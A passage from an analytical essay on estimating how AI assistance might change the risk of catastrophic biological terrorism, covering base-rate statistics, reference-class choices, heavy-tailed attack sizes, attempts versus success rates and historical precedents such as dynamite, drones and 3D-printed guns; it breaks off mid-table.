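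If an analyst thinks that, with AI assistance available, attacks would cause an epidemic at a rate of 5 percent a year, then AI adds 1.3 percentage points to a baseline of 3.7 percent, but 4.4 points to a baseline of 0.6 percent. An analyst who chooses a high baseline out of caution therefore understates the effect of AI.

Multiplying upper bounds also compounds their pessimism, as Quigley and colleagues point out. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a best estimate of 10 percent and an upper bound of 30 percent (invented figures). Multiplying the best estimates gives 0.1 percent, and multiplying the bounds gives 2.7 percent. The combined bound is 27 times the combined best estimate, although each step's bound is only three times its best estimate.

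A single estimate can also mislead in the other direction. In an example from Quigley and colleagues, a national audit found that 1 in 100 sepsis deaths was preventable, and a hospital that had changed its procedures then saw no preventable deaths in 50 patients. Their formula gives a risk of 0.8 percent, which they take as a sign of improvement. But if the risk had stayed at 1 percent, the hospital would have had a 61 percent chance of seeing none.

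### How little 80 quiet years prove

Righetti estimates that lone attackers currently have a 0.15 percent chance per year of causing an epidemic, and that this could rise to about 1 percent if AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. Someone who did not know which rate had applied since 1945 would learn very little from the record. The probability of 80 years without such an epidemic is e^(−0.12), or 0.89, at the lower rate and e^(−0.8), or 0.45, at the higher one. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower rate, and someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would end up 66 percent confident in the lower one.

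It would take about 350 quiet years to favour the lower rate by twenty to one. The record is better at ruling out high rates. At a rate of 5 percent a year, the chance of 80 quiet years is below 2 percent, and at 10 percent a year it is about 1 in 3,000.

In the debate about AI, someone who argues that the risk must be far below 1 percent a year because terrorists have always failed needs evidence beyond the number of years without a catastrophic attack, such as what went wrong inside Aum Shinrikyo. That number alone also neither refutes nor supports the view that the risk was already 1 percent a year before AI.

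### Changing the exposure

Counting years is a crude way to measure exposure because it gives 1950 and 2025 equal weight, though far more people can work with viruses now. Righetti puts the number who could engineer one at about 89,000, with a 90 percent range of 23,000 to 405,000. If, for illustration, this number grew steadily from zero over the 80 years, the total exposure would be about 3.6 million person-years. The Jeffreys prior then gives 0.14 epidemics per million person-years. Multiplying that rate by today's 89,000 people gives 1.2 percent a year, twice the estimate from calendar years.

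The risk can also be estimated per attempt. The START database lists 28 biological attacks or attempted attacks from 1990 to 2024, or 0.8 a year, and none caused an epidemic. The upper bound on the probability that an attempt causes an epidemic is about 10 percent, and the Jeffreys mean is 1.7 percent.

| Exposure | Upper bound, per year | Laplace, per year | Jeffreys, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
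| 80 years | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 35 years, 1990–2024 | 8% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 28 attacks or attempts, 1990–2024 | 8% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 3.6 million person-years, growing steadily | 7% | 2.5% | 1.2% |

Counting attempts gives almost the same annual figures as counting the years they cover. With no successes in 28 attempts over 35 years, the chance per attempt is roughly a constant divided by 28. Multiplying that by the average number of attempts per year, 28/35, gives the same constant divided by 35. Counting attempts or people becomes useful when the forecaster expects their number to change. If attempts doubled next year, a forecast based on attempts would double, but one based on calendar years would stay the same.

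Many of the 28 cases involved toxins, so they were not really attempts to start an epidemic. If only ten of the 28 could have caused an epidemic, the upper bound per attempt would be 26 percent instead of 10 percent.

### The reference class problem

The reference class problem is that different sets of past cases, each reasonable, give different rates. With the Jeffreys prior, the class of deliberate epidemics caused by non-state actors since 1945 gives 0.6 percent a year. That estimate excludes the Rajneeshee outbreak, and counting it triples the rate to 1.9 percent. A forecaster might instead include states and start in 1900, treating Japan's biological attacks on China as one event in about 125 years, which gives 1.2 percent.

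The choice of period can matter even when everyone agrees on what to count. In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, White (2013) gives the example of American presidential assassinations. A forecaster in 1864 would have found no cases and expected none in the next 40 years, but assassins killed three of the ten presidents in office between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who used the previous 40 years would have expected five killings during the twentieth century, but there was only one after 1901. Laplace's rule would have helped the 1864 forecaster only a little. After 15 completed presidencies, it gives about 6 percent per president, far below the 30 percent that followed.

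Clauset and Woodard show how much estimates from terrorism data can vary with the class of attacks used. They estimate a 35 percent chance of at least one attack the size of 9/11 between 1968 and 2007 using all deadly attacks, and 47.5 percent using only international ones. The true probability cannot be higher for international attacks than for all attacks, but the two estimates have wide margins of error that overlap. For attacks in economically developed countries, the estimate is 3 percent if the model fits all deadly attacks there and 23 percent if it fits only those that killed at least ten people. For chemical and biological attacks, it is 2.3 percent, or about 0.06 percent a year.

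Splitting an empty record into finer classes can also inflate the total estimated probability. If an analyst divides possible epidemics into ten types and applies the Jeffreys prior to each, every type gets 0.6 percent a year and the total is 6 percent, even though the combined record is still 80 years without an event. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes the same problem in reliability engineering, where analysts monitor many possible failures that have never occurred and need methods that account for how many there are.

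A common remedy is to average the estimates from several classes. Suppose three classes give 0.06, 0.6 and 6 percent a year. Their ordinary average is 2.2 percent, nearly all of it due to the highest estimate, while their geometric mean is 0.6 percent. The ordinary average is correct for someone who thinks each class has a one-in-three chance of being the right guide. But forecasters often use equal weights just because they cannot choose, and then anyone can move the answer by adding another class. Clauset and Woodard decided not to average their own models because averaging can hide uncertainty about the largest events and produce margins of error that are too narrow.

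Engineers often pool data from similar equipment instead. Atwood (2014) reviews methods for doing this, including hierarchical models, which treat the failure rates of different components as draws from a shared distribution and estimate them together. Data from the other components then improve the estimates for those with little data. Engineers can also break a complex system into parts and estimate each separately. An analyst could pool chemical and biological plots, for example, but would first have to decide whether they are similar enough, which is the reference class problem again.

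While working on the German Enigma cipher, I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a way to estimate the chance of something new from how many things have appeared exactly once. Their method doesn't require choosing a class for the unseen event. If 5 of 28 attacks (the 5 is invented) each used a method that no other attack used, the chance that the next one would use a new method is about 5 in 28, or 18 percent. This estimates how often attackers will try something new, and most new methods will fail or kill few people.

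### How large the next attack could be

Two threats with the same annual probability can have very different death tolls. In Clauset and Woodard's data, the sizes of attacks roughly follow a power law, in which the probability of an attack that kills *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−α). They estimate α at 2.4 for attacks that kill at least ten people. At that value, about one in 25 of these attacks kills at least 100. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed because very large attacks are still common enough that one can kill far more people than any earlier attack.

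Clauset and Woodard use a New York death toll of 2,749 for 9/11. Under the power law, the probability that an attack with at least ten deaths kills at least that many people is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 0.0004. Their data contain 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, so the expected number at least as large as 9/11 is 0.38. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32 percent.

In their full method, they refit the models to thousands of random resamples of the data and also try other tail shapes. They left 9/11 out of the fitting, so the largest attack they used was the 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500. The estimates therefore extrapolate to an attack more than five times as large.

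| Shape of the tail | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Power law, from ten deaths upwards | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |

The data could not show which shape was right.

Heavy tails can also mean that most expected deaths come from events larger than any yet seen, but this depends on α. If α is 2.4, attacks larger than 9/11 account for about 11 percent of the expected deaths from attacks that kill at least ten. At 2.2 the share is about a third, and at 2.1 it is 57 percent. At 2 or below, the average number of deaths per attack is infinite unless something limits the size of an attack. Clauset and Woodard's estimate for international attacks is 1.93. If that pattern continued up to the world population, about 80 percent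 of expected deaths would come from attacks larger than 9/11.

Biological attacks may be a stronger case, because an infection can keep spreading after the attack. The 546 deaths from CBRN agents in the START database average about 16 a year. For attackers without AI assistance, Righetti's model gives about 2,000 expected deaths a year from a kind of epidemic that no lone attacker has ever caused. That figure comes from his assumptions about rare events, and the death records cannot confirm it.

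### Objections to extrapolating the tail

The other statisticians who discussed Clauset and Woodard's paper in the same journal questioned whether such fits can support forecasts of the largest attacks. Mohler (2013) notes that with α at 2.4, there is a 5 percent chance that the largest of 994 attacks kills more than about 12,000 people, and a 1 percent chance that it kills more than 37,000. He doubts that knives or firearms could kill that many people. If they cannot, a single power law for all weapons is wrong for the largest attacks, which are the ones that matter most to the forecast.

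Mohler also refitted the data on explosives, the weapon with the highest estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack. A single power law fits the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings badly. When he let the curve bend at 80 deaths, the estimated chance fell from 37 percent to about 4 percent. He chose the bend by eye, and he concedes that the 43 attacks beyond it may be too few to estimate a tail. Even so, this small adjustment changed the estimate ninefold, so the data constrain it only weakly.

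The margins of error may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) simulated attacks with a known probability of catastrophe and checked how often Clauset and Woodard's 90 percent intervals contained it. The intervals did so about 90 percent of the time in four of the six set-ups, but only 64 and 71 percent of the time in the other two.

Schoenberg (2013) compares attacks with earthquakes, whose sizes also follow something close to a power law. For some earthquake records, a curve that drops faster for the largest events fits slightly better, and applying such a curve to attacks might make 9/11 an outlier after all. Earthquakes also cluster, and he expects attacks to do the same, although the method treats attacks as independent. Unlike earthquakes, terrorists and governments can read a forecast and change their plans. Schoenberg still considers the analysis sensible as a description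 of past attacks and a guide to broad trends.

These objections are stronger for chemical and biological attacks. Clauset and Woodard's estimate of 2.3 percent for such attacks has a 90 percent interval of 0 to 8.5 percent, because there are so few of any size to fit a model to.

### Survivorship bias

The Poisson calculation is misleading for human extinction because of survivorship bias. It assumes that the person reading the record could have found an extinction in it, but nobody would have survived to read that record. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 percent for the past thousand years. The chance of surviving that long would be about 1 in 22,000, but anyone alive to check would find no extinctions in the record. They would find the same if the risk had been a thousand times lower. Philosophers dispute whether people can treat their own existence as evidence that the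 risk was low.

The bias almost disappears when an event leaves most people alive. Righetti's range for deaths in a deliberate epidemic goes up to 10 million, or about one person in 800, so almost everyone would survive to record it. Weighting each possible history by the number of people left to observe it would change the 0.6 percent estimate by about a tenth of one percent of its value. The correction would be larger for a war or epidemic that killed half of humanity, but terrorists could have caused many epidemics since 1945 and left plenty of people to record them.

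## When a capability jump makes the old rate misleading

Laplace's rule, the Jeffreys prior and the rule of three each turn a record into a single yearly rate, which is enough while conditions stay the same. To predict how a new tool will change that rate, a forecaster has to split the rate into the number of attempts per year and the chance that each attempt succeeds, because many attempts that rarely succeed can produce the same rate as a few that often do.

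### Two worlds with the same past rate

Two worlds can have the same 0.1 percent annual risk of a catastrophic attack for different reasons. In the first, ten groups try every year, and each has a 0.01 percent chance of success. In the second, someone tries about once a century and has a 10 percent chance. Both worlds have a 92 percent chance of going 80 years without a catastrophe, so we can't tell them apart by counting past catastrophes. If a new tool added 10 percentage points to every attacker's chance of success and attempts stayed as frequent, the annual risk would rise to about 65 percent in the first world and 0.2 percent in the second.

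| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 0.01 |
| Chance of success before the tool | 0.01% | 10% |
| Expected successes per year before | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Chance of success with the tool | 10.01% | 20% |
| Expected successes per year after | 1.001 | 0.002 |
| Increase | About a thousandfold | Twofold |

In the first world, people can now expect about one catastrophe a year. In the second, they can expect one every 500 years instead of one every 1,000.

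The risk was capability-limited in the first world, where many people tried and nearly all failed, and intent-limited in the second, where few people tried. No tool can raise the chance of success above 100 percent, so if the number of attempts stays the same, the rate can rise at most ten-thousandfold in the first world and tenfold in the second.

The contrast depends on the tool adding the same number of percentage points to an attacker's chance of success in both worlds. If it multiplied every attacker's chance by ten instead, both rates would rise to 0.01 a year. The more realistic assumption depends on what the tool replaces. A tool that did most of the work itself would bring everyone to about the same level, so the least capable would gain the most. If the tool removed only one cause of failure among many, it would multiply whatever chance an attacker already had, and someone who started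 with almost no chance would still have very little. Righetti assumes an additive gain for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. In his main scenario, AI raises the share of them who could complete the laboratory work from about 1 percent to 11 percent.

### What the record of attempts adds

Counting attempts would easily distinguish the two worlds. Over 80 years, the first would produce about 800 attempts, nearly all of them failures. The second would produce an average of 0.8, with a 45 percent chance of none.

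The real record lies somewhere between these extremes, depending on what counts as an attempt. The START database lists 130 attempts to obtain a biological agent over 35 years, or 3.7 a year, which looks like the first world. But many of those people wanted toxins. Righetti counts only people with science degrees who might have turned to an epidemic agent if they could, and settles on about two in 30 years, or 0.07 a year, which is closer to the second world. A tool that added 10 percentage points to the chance of success would cause 0.37 extra successes a year on the first count and 0.007 on the second.

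Missing cases could reverse that conclusion. If secret attempts outnumbered public ones by thirty to one, as some specialists believe they do for ricin, the narrower count would rise to about two a year. Police and intelligence services may know of failures that were never made public, so they are better placed to judge whether secret attempts are that common. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that analysts of cyberattacks have a huge sample of successes and failures, but there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. With so few cases, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people.

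Both worlds can also exist at once, in different groups of people. Righetti's estimates for lone attackers imply that the world's roughly 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology together make one attempt every 22 years, and that each attempt has about a 15 percent chance of producing a virus and overcoming the practical obstacles. They also imply that some 200 million people with less relevant training together make about two attempts a year, each with about a 0.025 percent chance of success. Help that made little difference to the first group could greatly increase the second group's chance of success.

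### More attempts when success is easier

The two-worlds example holds the number of attempts fixed, but people are more likely to try something they expect to work. Righetti points out that someone who expects a year of work and a 1 percent chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20 percent chance. If attempts rose in proportion to the chance of success, a capability gain that made each attempt ten times as likely to succeed would raise the yearly rate of successful attempts a hundredfold.

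Righetti assumes a much weaker response. When AI raises the graduates' chance of success elevenfold, he doubles the number who try, and he does the same for people without such degrees. With his rounded inputs, the extra attempts still account for about half of the risk that AI adds.

In the same scenario, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises about tenfold, but the yearly risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers much less likely than specialists to try. The estimated increase in risk therefore depends heavily on a guess about the intentions of people who have never been able to engineer a virus.

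Would-be attackers act on their beliefs about a tool, and those beliefs may be wrong. Alarming publicity could persuade more people to try even if the tool gave them no real help, which would lead to more failed attempts. A tool that helped a great deal without anyone noticing would raise the success rate without changing the number of attempts.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, assess attempts, success and severity separately for catastrophic terrorism. They think AI help with planning will probably increase both attempts and success. They are less sure that it would make attacks more severe, because physical barriers to carrying one out would remain. Skills that fighters bring home from war zones would probably raise the success rate without increasing attempts. The researchers judge only the direction of each change and warn readers not to infer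 that the effects are large.

The number of attempts can also change for reasons unrelated to any tool. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, according to figures Righetti cites. COVID-19 showed how much damage an epidemic can do, but it does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or the Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

### Guns, vehicles and the choice of weapon

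A terrorist who could use a biological weapon may still prefer something simpler. Ramming people with a vehicle takes little skill or preparation, as Bergen notes in CTC Sentinel. Such attacks killed eight people in Manhattan in 2017 and 14 in New Orleans in 2025. While simple methods remain available, a tool that makes biological weapons easier to build may not make those weapons anyone's first choice.

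The same preference can produce a sudden change. As an invented example, suppose 100 groups a year are planning violence, and each would abandon its conventional plot only for a weapon with at least a 5 percent chance of working. If a tool raises that chance from 1 to 4 percent, no group switches. Once the chance reaches 6 percent, all 100 switch, and the expected number of successful attacks with the weapon rises from zero to six a year. Real groups would have different cut-offs, so the change would be more gradual, but it could still be much faster than the improvement in the tool.

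The number of biological attempts could rise sharply even if few attackers switched to biological weapons. Clauset and Woodard's middle scenario had 2,000 deadly terrorist attacks a year worldwide. If 1 percent of those attacks were biological attempts instead, there would be 20 attempts a year, compared with 0.8 biological attacks or attempts a year in the START data.

Terrorist groups might not switch to epidemic weapons even if they could. Righetti reports that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. One possible reason is that an epidemic would also kill people the groups regard as their own. Lone attackers may have fewer people they want to protect. Many terrorists also want attention for a cause more than the highest possible death toll, so even a reliable epidemic weapon might not appeal to them.

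Terrorists change methods when a new one proves practical. Bergen quotes the scholars Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian, who describe terrorists as "often capable adopters" of technology, though not pioneers. Kempkey and colleagues give the example of Mexican cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Aum Shinrikyo turned to sarin after its biological weapons efforts had failed several times.

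Impatience also limits how many people AI can help. Righetti estimates that of those who put a month into such a project, about 32 percent would keep going for three months and only 8 percent for a year. AI that allowed novices to succeed in three months would therefore help four times as many of them as AI that still required a year of work. He concludes that AI may have to be very good before it makes much difference to novices.

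### Steps that must all succeed

An attack usually requires several steps to succeed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies the chances of passing each step, given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones. If an attacker has two independent routes past an obstacle, with chances *a* and *b*, the chance of getting past it is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Two routes with a 10 percent chance each give 19 percent, so opening the second route adds almost its full chance to that of the first, whereas making a required step easier multiplies the existing chance of success.

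The table below shows a chain of five steps, each of which starts with a 10 percent chance (invented figures).

| Chance at each improved step | Overall chance if all five improve | Overall chance if only one improves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 0.24% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.005% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.007% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.009% |

If only one step improves, the other four keep the overall chance tiny. Bergen gives an example from 2022, when researchers used a drug-discovery AI model to generate thousands of potentially toxic compounds within hours. He cites the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's caution that a list of compounds does not mean anyone could make them or that they would be stable and effective.

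If all five steps improve together, steady progress can produce a sudden rise in risk. With ten attempts a year, raising the chance of success at each step from 30 to 70 percent increases the expected number of successful attacks from about one every 40 years to about 1.7 a year. A forecaster who looked only at successful attacks might see nothing unusual during the early improvement and conclude that the tool was harmless.

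Small gains at many steps can matter more than a large gain at one. In a five-step chain, doubling the chance of success at every step from 10 to 20 percent multiplies the overall chance by 32, while making a single step certain multiplies it by only ten. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns an AI model for designing proteins, uses this reasoning to argue that a biological tool can be a serious concern even if it cannot change the chain on its own, because easing several steps in effect shortens the chain.

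That argument comes from *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020), which uses a mathematical model to examine which attackers are most likely to cause a biological disaster. Sandberg and Nelson assume that resources and skill follow a power law, with many weak actors and a few very strong ones, and that an actor's chance of passing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with strength. When an attack requires many steps, a strong actor is the most likely source, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. In their model, if the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit who can succeed. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a tool eases the hardest step or one that most attackers could already manage.

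Multiplying average chances can also badly underestimate the chance of success when the same people tend to pass every step. Suppose one attacker in ten has a 90 percent chance of passing each of five steps, and the other nine have a 10 percent chance. The average chance per step is 18 percent, and multiplying five of those gives 0.02 percent. The actual average chance of passing all five steps is 5.9 percent, about 300 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the one capable attacker. Righetti allows for this by giving people who have completed the laboratory work a better chance of overcoming the practical obstacles that follow. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* leaves such correlations out of its model.

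### Defences that improve at the same time

Better defences could offset a gain in attackers' capability, but how much better they must be depends on how many people are attempting attacks. In the first of the two worlds, defenders would have to stop 99.9 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed to bring the rate back to 0.1 percent a year. In the second, they would have to stop half. Stopping 90 percent would leave the first world at a hundred times its original rate and the second below its original rate.

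Some defences apply only to the risk that AI adds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies this added harm by a factor that depends on how a developer releases a model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access, less than 1 if only approved users have access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the model, because users can then copy it and remove its safeguards.

Measures that protect against every attacker also reduce the risk that existed before AI. David Manheim, founder of the research group Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Rapid vaccine distribution, for instance, would limit the harm from a natural epidemic, a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. If defences kept pace with the new tools, the old rate would remain accurate, but a forecaster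 who relies on this is predicting the actions of defenders as well as attackers.

### The case that the record still binds

The best reason to keep using the old rate is that people who already have the skills rarely use them to attack anyone. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, Transformer reports, and many more people have advanced training now than 25 years ago. Yet the 2001 anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. If a large increase in the number of capable people has not produced more attacks, another increase might not either.

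This evidence is strongest for trained scientists. It is weaker for people who want to commit mass murder but lack the training, because no one has observed what they would do if they had it. Still, Righetti thinks specialists are more likely to try than others, since they know the option exists and have a better chance of succeeding. If he is right, the low rate among specialists is, if anything, too high an estimate for everyone else.

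Lentzos and colleagues argue in their 2024 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that technical possibility does not determine which weapons people use. Some of the main scientific and technological advances of the previous two decades had not been used in offensive weapons, and social and technological circumstances shape what states and violent groups choose. This argument would still hold if AI made the work much easier.

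Their other main argument, from the poor results of past programmes, supports the old rate only while the work stays hard. It attributes those results to difficulty, which implies that the risk is limited by capability, and that kind of risk is the most sensitive to a tool that makes the work easier. In 2024 they had good reason to expect the work to stay hard, because they considered hands-on skill the main barrier. But their evidence about AI, which included a British assessment from July 2023 that likened it to an extremely junior intelligence analyst, no longer describes current models.

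### The case that it does not

The opposing case starts from the observation that almost no one both knows how to make a biological weapon and wants to use one. *Dark Speculation* (2025) attributes this point to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and describes AI as a way for people who want to use such a weapon to gain the skills to make it. On this view, a century without a catastrophe shows that expertise and intent rarely coincided, and with AI an attacker might no longer need to be an expert.

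Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that if there were an easy way to kill millions, many malicious but otherwise average people would use it, and that "sooner or later one of them will do it" (quoted in Transformer). *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that bioterrorism is rare mostly because of the limits of technology, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that groups like Aum Shinrikyo could do far more damage with AI assistance.

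Aum is good evidence that such groups exist, and al-Qaeda's interest in these weapons is well documented. Bergen writes that before 9/11 Osama bin Laden met a Pakistani nuclear scientist in Afghanistan and discussed a nuclear bomb with him. But two or three groups in several decades are far fewer than the strongest warnings assume. The two sides disagree mainly about the size of this hidden demand, and the record of successful attacks provides almost no evidence about it.

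Bergen thinks officials in the Bush administration might have been more sceptical of the threat if they had known how little earlier groups had achieved with such weapons. But he blames those failures on barriers to capability that he expects to fall, so he can dismiss the fears of 2003 and still take those of 2026 seriously.

He adds that militants are often well educated. In 2006, he and Swati Pandey studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks. All the masterminds had university degrees, and more than half of the jihadists who had attended university had studied scientific or technical subjects. Such people would find it easier than most to use new tools. But their education also makes it harder to blame the failures on a general lack of schooling. These men probably lacked something more specific, such as laboratory experience, or they may have preferred bombs.

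Bergen also thinks the current warnings are more credible because they come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. Those leaders are well placed to know what their models can do, but they have no special knowledge of how many terrorists would use them to build catastrophic weapons. His own examples of shootings and vehicle attacks suggest that most would not. His argument that the barriers are falling is more convincing than his implication that terrorists will rush to take advantage.

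### Which parts of the old rate survive

A capability jump rarely makes the whole record useless. What a forecaster can keep depends on what has changed.

| Change | What the forecaster can keep | What needs a new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People who already try become more likely to succeed | Attempts per year | Chance of success |
| People without training become capable | Attempts per trained specialist | How many others are now capable, and how many of them try |
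| The weapon becomes attractive enough to replace guns or vehicles | Total number of violent plots | Share of plots that use it, and their chance of success |
| A step that was never the main obstacle becomes easier | Nearly everything | Little, until the harder steps ease as well |
| Successful attacks become deadlier | Frequency of success | Number of deaths per attack |
| Defences improve | Attempts per year, at least at first | Chance of success and deaths per attack |

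If only the chance of success changes, the old rate of attempts is a ceiling on the new rate of successes, since there cannot be more successes than attempts. The START data record 28 biological attacks and attempts, which puts the ceiling at 0.8 successes a year. If only ten of the 28 could have caused an epidemic, the ceiling falls to about 0.3 a year. Unrecorded attempts would raise it. Even the lower ceiling is too high to be reassuring, but it rules out the most extreme forecasts unless more people start trying.

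Old failures can also remain useful evidence, depending on what caused them. Those that a competent adviser might have prevented, perhaps including Aum Shinrikyo's, lose much of their value. A plot that police stopped through an informant remains relevant, because better technical advice would probably not have saved it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 28 attempts failed for reasons AI would now remove. Discarding those would leave 14 failures and raise the upper bound on the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic from about 10 percent to 19 percent. Public accounts often lack the detail needed to tell why a plot failed, so the analyst would have to guess in many cases.

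## What happened to misuse after earlier technological jumps

Attackers have had many chances to adopt new technologies, and forecasters can treat those chances as a separate reference class, with the technology as the unit of exposure instead of the year or the attempt. For each technology, a forecaster needs to know when attackers could first get it, when they first used it, whether its use became common, and how governments responded.

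### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945 and bombed Hiroshima three weeks later. No state has used one in war since Nagasaki, and as far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had one.

Other states built nuclear weapons more slowly than many people feared. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face 25. China tested a weapon in 1964, Israel probably built its first in the late 1960s, and India tested a device in 1974. That made at most seven nuclear powers by 1975. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine today, not including South Africa, which gave up its weapons.

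A simple base rate would have come closer than Kennedy's figures. By 1963 three states had followed the United States, or about one every six years. At that rate there would have been six nuclear powers by 1975, which is nearly right, and 14 or 15 by 2026, which is too high.

But Kennedy warned of this spread "unless we are successful" in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. If the treaties slowed the spread, the warning may have helped prevent what it described. Anyone who cites his 1963 warning as proof that leaders exaggerate new dangers is assuming the treaties made little difference.

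Cost and materials also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). A bomb needs material that only large industrial plants can produce, so understanding the physics would not be enough for a group to build one.

### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. It made nitroglycerine much safer to handle, which suited miners and tunnel builders. According to an essay in the Australian magazine Overland, the Fenians, Irish revolutionaries, were the first to see dynamite's value as a weapon. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) gives the killing of Tsar Alexander II in 1881, 14 years after the patent, as an early use. Anarchists then carried out hundreds of bombings around the world. Hammes describes a feedback loop in which successful bombings drew recruits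 to anarchism, who then carried out more bombings and improved the tactics.

The book Hammes was reviewing, Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Power to the People*, examines how terrorists adopt technology. Cronin counted 1,291 bombings, the vast majority within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This suggests that dynamite became available to attackers at different times in different places, as production spread. The pattern may also arise partly because factories, mines and radical movements all tended to be in industrial regions.

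Some of these attackers would have used other bombs if dynamite had not existed. Italian revolutionaries tried to kill Napoleon III with hand-thrown bombs in 1858, and radicals kept using variants of that design for decades after dynamite became available. The number of dynamite bombings therefore overstates how much violence dynamite added.

European governments regulated explosives, and Hammes reports that bombings fell as a result. The United States did not, and anarchists and unionists carried out 216 bombings there between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year. By 1908 The New York Times reported a bombing a month in Chicago alone, so either the political bombings came in bursts or other people planted many of the city's bombs. A bomb on Wall Street in 1920 killed 30 people and wounded more than 300. Half a century after dynamite was patented, attacks with it were common in some places,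 but none had come close to killing a thousand people.

### Gene synthesis

Scientists published reconstructions of poliovirus in 2002, the 1918 influenza virus in 2005 and horsepox in 2018. Each publication raised public concern about misuse, and many companies that make DNA to order now screen their orders. No attacker is known to have used a reconstructed virus.

Twenty-four years without misuse are weak evidence, because by the rule of three they rule out only rates above about 12 percent a year. It is also unclear when to start counting. The 2002 work showed what a specialist laboratory could do, which is very different from a product that anyone can buy. The delay between availability and misuse began years ago for trained scientists, but it has not begun for would-be attackers if they still can't do this work. The scientists' restraint is better evidence about their intent than about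 how difficult misuse is.

### Consumer drones and printed guns

Companies began selling camera drones to ordinary consumers around 2010, and armed groups were using them within about five years. Hammes recounts that separatists in Ukraine used small drones to attack four ammunition depots from 2015 to 2017, destroying hundreds of thousands of tons of ammunition. In 2017 the Islamic State flew 70 drone missions in 24 hours and nearly stopped Iraqi forces from moving. Mexican cartels started later but expanded their drone attacks quickly between 2020 and 2022.

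Plans for 3D-printed guns spread faster than the guns themselves. In 2013 an American group published plans for a pistol that people could make almost entirely on a 3D printer. Users downloaded the plans about 100,000 times within days, before the State Department had the group take them down, and copies stayed online. The best-known early attack came six years later in Halle, Germany, where a man with homemade guns, some with printed parts, killed two people after failing to get into a synagogue. His guns jammed repeatedly. Police in New York said that a pistol they seized after the killing of an insurance executive in December 2024 appeared to be printed. Attacks with printed guns remain rare compared with attacks using factory-made ones.

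The printed gun is probably the closest of these precedents to AI advice, because the knowledge spread digitally. Nearly everyone who wanted the plans could get them within a week, but most people who wanted to shoot someone already had an easier way to get a gun.

| Technology | Available | First known use in an attack | Became common? | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1945, by a state; never by a non-state group | No | Treaties and control of materials |
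| Dynamite | 1867 | By 1881 | Yes, from the 1880s | Regulation of explosives in Europe, much less in the United States |
| Gene synthesis of viruses | 2002, for specialists | None known | No | Screening of orders |
| Consumer drones | About 2010 | By 2015 | Yes, in some conflicts from 2017 | Jamming and flight restrictions |
| Printed guns | 2013 | By 2019 | No | Laws on plans and untraceable guns |

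### What separates quick adoption from long delay

Several researchers have tried to list what makes a technology attractive to terrorists. In 2007 Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman proposed nine features whose initials spell MURDEROUS, including reliable, obtainable and uncomplicated. Cronin's list includes cheap, simple to use, easy to conceal and commercially available. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, reduce both lists to what a tool can do, how easily a terrorist can use it, and what effect it has on victims and audiences. They note that nobody has tested either list against data.

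Applying similar criteria to the five cases gives the following rough judgements.

| Technology | Cost | Reliability | Skill needed | Fit with attackers' aims | Control of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
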